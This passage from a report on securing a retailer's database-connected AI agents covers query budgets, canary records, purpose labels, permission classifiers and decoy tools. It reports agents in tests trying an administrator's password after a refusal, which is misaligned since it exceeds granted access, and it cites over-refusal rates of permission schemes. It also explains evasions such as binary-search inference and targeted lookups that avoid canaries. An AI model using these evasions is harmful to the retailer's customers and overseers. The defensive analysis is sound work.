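- the underlying facts that the answers depend on
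- the distinct conditions and results of the queries

A query that returns two columns for three people uses six units of the first budget. Querying those columns separately afterwards for the same people uses no more of the first budget, but each new query uses some of the third.

FactGate doesn't limit what someone can infer. An attacker can work out a 64-bit value in 64 queries by asking whether it is above or below successive values, which is within the default third budget of 128. FactGate's refusals also leak information, as refusals do in query auditing.

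With these exact counts, FactGate's queries took between 21.8 and 144 times as long as direct ones. It accepted 55% of the 40 model-written queries that Wu held out for testing, partly because it doesn't support subqueries or `OR`. It also works on fixed reporting copies, so it would suit an analyst's agent better than one that needs the latest delivery status. The retailer can count distinct customer numbers with much less computation, but it would also need a daily quota to stop someone from getting around the session limit by opening new tickets.

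### Separate accounts and stated purposes

The retailer could use one account that can only look up records and another that can only add replies. Any attempt to write through the lookup account would then fail and show up in the log, and someone who stole its password couldn't use it to change anything. The retailer would have to manage a second set of credentials. An agent that can use both accounts could still steal data by reading an address with one and sending it with the other.

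Banning such combinations can stop useful work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested bans derived from a fictional company's policy. The bans blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments.

Another approach is to attach a purpose to each query. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces this to Hippocratic databases, which label data with its permitted purposes when a company collects it and filter queries by those purposes. Byun and Li formalised the idea in 2008. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) cites Data Guard, a recent system of this kind for large data warehouses.

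If the retailer labelled dates of birth "age checks only", a query for them with the purpose "delivery" would fail. Someone would have to label every column and keep the labels up to date. The model shouldn't choose the purpose, because a hijacked agent could write "age check" on any query.

Noyan tested a classifier that reads the task description and chooses the permissions before the agent starts. It was trained on 500 invented tasks and tested on another 100. The measure of exposure covered 15 permissions and gave riskier ones more weight. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the total exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. However, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, while Noyan's target was under 10%, and the 84.4% includes these wrongly removed permissions.

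At that rate, about 420 of the support agent's 2,000 daily sessions could include a refusal even without an attack. The classifier would reduce the damage an exploit could do, but its refusals would be a poor sign that one was happening. It would also have to read the customer's message, which the attacker may have written.

### Where to put canary records

A canary record is a false record that no legitimate task needs, so any access to it is suspicious. An article published by Symantec (2003), which calls these decoys honeytokens, describes a hospital that adds a patient called John F. Kennedy to its database. No real patient has that name, but an employee browsing for interesting patients may open the record. Fake card numbers scattered through a table can also reveal that someone has copied the whole table. The article cautions that someone who opens a decoy may only be confused, so staff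 still need other evidence.

The retailer should give its canaries plausible names, addresses and orders. It should spread them throughout the table, because a query with `LIMIT 300` may return 300 neighbouring rows. It should also assign some ordinary order numbers to canaries, in case an attacker tries numbers one after another. Staff then have to exclude the false customers from mailings and sales figures.

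Detecting access to a decoy record can be harder than creating the record. Thinkst's *Canarytokens.org* notes that Microsoft's SQL Server can't trigger an action when someone reads a row. It instead uses a decoy view, a stored query that looks like a table and sends a network signal when someone reads it. Canarytokens' *SQL Server Canarytoken* offers a ready-made alert for a whole table, but the alert gives the address of a name server rather than the database. For calls by the agent, the host can search each result for decoy customer numbers. That search would miss a thief who connected directly with a stolen password, so the retailer would need a check at the database too.

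Cossack Labs' *Intrusion Detection* describes a product that detects decoy records while decrypting data. When it finds one, it can log the access, run a script or shut itself down. An automatic shutdown would be risky for the retailer, because one harmless broad query could stop the whole service.

### The chance of reading a canary

Suppose a table has N records, of which k are canaries, and someone reads n different records at random. The chance that the first isn't a canary is (N − k)/N, the chance that the second isn't either is (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. When n is small compared with N:

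chance of reading at least one canary ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

For a table of 50,000 customers, the results are:

| Records read at random | 10 canaries | 100 canaries | 500 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 300 | 6% | 45% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| All 50,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The retailer would have to make 1% of its customer records decoys to have a 95% chance of catching a read of random records as large as the one in session 1174. But a single decoy would be enough to catch a copy of the full table.

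An attacker who spreads the reads over many sessions has the same chance of hitting a canary. Reading one random record in each of 300 sessions gives a 45% chance of hitting at least one of 100 canaries, even if the retailer never connects the sessions.

Someone who looks up a particular real person, such as a neighbour whose address he wants, has practically no chance of reading a canary record, however many there are. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, describe the same limit for decoy passwords. If a prompt contains one real password and four decoys, an attacker who picks one at random takes a decoy 80% of the time. The decoys can lose this advantage if something in the prompt reveals which password works.

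Harmless broad reads set off canaries too. Paes de Barros warned in a 2003 mailing-list message, *Honeytokens and detection*, that any program that runs `SELECT *` on the table can trigger the alarm. The retailer's nightly export would do so every time. The retailer could expect one such alert at 02:00 from the export account and investigate any other, or remove the canaries from the export. It could also put different canaries in the exported copy. If a stranger later wrote to a canary's email address, the retailer would know which copy had leaked.

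Decoy tools work on the same principle. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that adds tools with names such as `admin_shell` to the agent's list and treats any call to them as a confirmed injection, with 100% precision. That figure holds only if harmless agents never call these tools. An agent that has just had a call refused might try `admin_shell` on its own, as some agents in Kaya and colleagues' tests tried an administrator's password.

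### What a safer SQL agent gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter design for agents that answer questions from databases. The model writes the SQL query and the code to analyse the results before anyone retrieves the data. Ordinary software then runs both. The model never reads the rows, so text planted in the database can't influence it. The analysis code runs in a sandbox with only the connections it needs.

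The model can no longer look at the results and decide whether they answer the question. It can still write one query and chart the results, but it can't notice that a column is empty and try another query. This would be a serious loss for an agent like the one Liu and colleagues studied, which mostly used its queries to explore the data. Queries could still be checked with `EXPLAIN`, since it returns no rows.

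The design doesn't protect against a malicious user, because the model still has to read the user's question. Data can also leak through a permitted answer or chart.

For a retailer's customer-service chatbot, the researchers suggest a fixed list of actions or a rule that the model can't access another customer's data during the session. Both would help with monitoring, because a call for an unlisted action or another customer's data would be a clear anomaly. The researchers reason from case studies and don't measure how much less useful each restriction would make the chatbot.

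### Fixed limits or broad access

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want fixed limits first, arguing that detectors based on language models will remain unreliable. They recommend that companies build agents for particular jobs instead of trying to secure general-purpose ones. Noyan adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, while an attacker needs only one phrasing that the monitor misses.

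Sophos argues in SC Media that restricting agents too much makes companies' pilot projects fail, because the most useful agents need private data, outside content and the ability to act. It also says that no mainstream agent software has adopted the stricter designs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) gives a technical reason for broad access: nobody may know what data an agent needs until it starts work. Asking the user each time causes permission fatigue.

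The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sophos, a security vendor, recommends assuming that an attacker will take over the model, then containing the damage. It proposes full audit logs, but also fixed limits outside the model, such as tools that can contact only approved addresses. Sophos doesn't trust detection alone either, and cites a study in which human attackers got past all 12 defences tested.

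The dispute is mostly about whether a company can list an agent's needs in advance. The retailer can do this for its support agent, which needs only one customer's records and tickets, so fixed limits should come first for that agent. It can't do this for an analyst's agent that has to explore hundreds of tables. The retailer could let that agent read most tables freely, block salaries and customers' addresses by default, and log every request for an exception. Monitoring would then have to cover the tables the agent can read freely, where an exploit may never cause a refusal.
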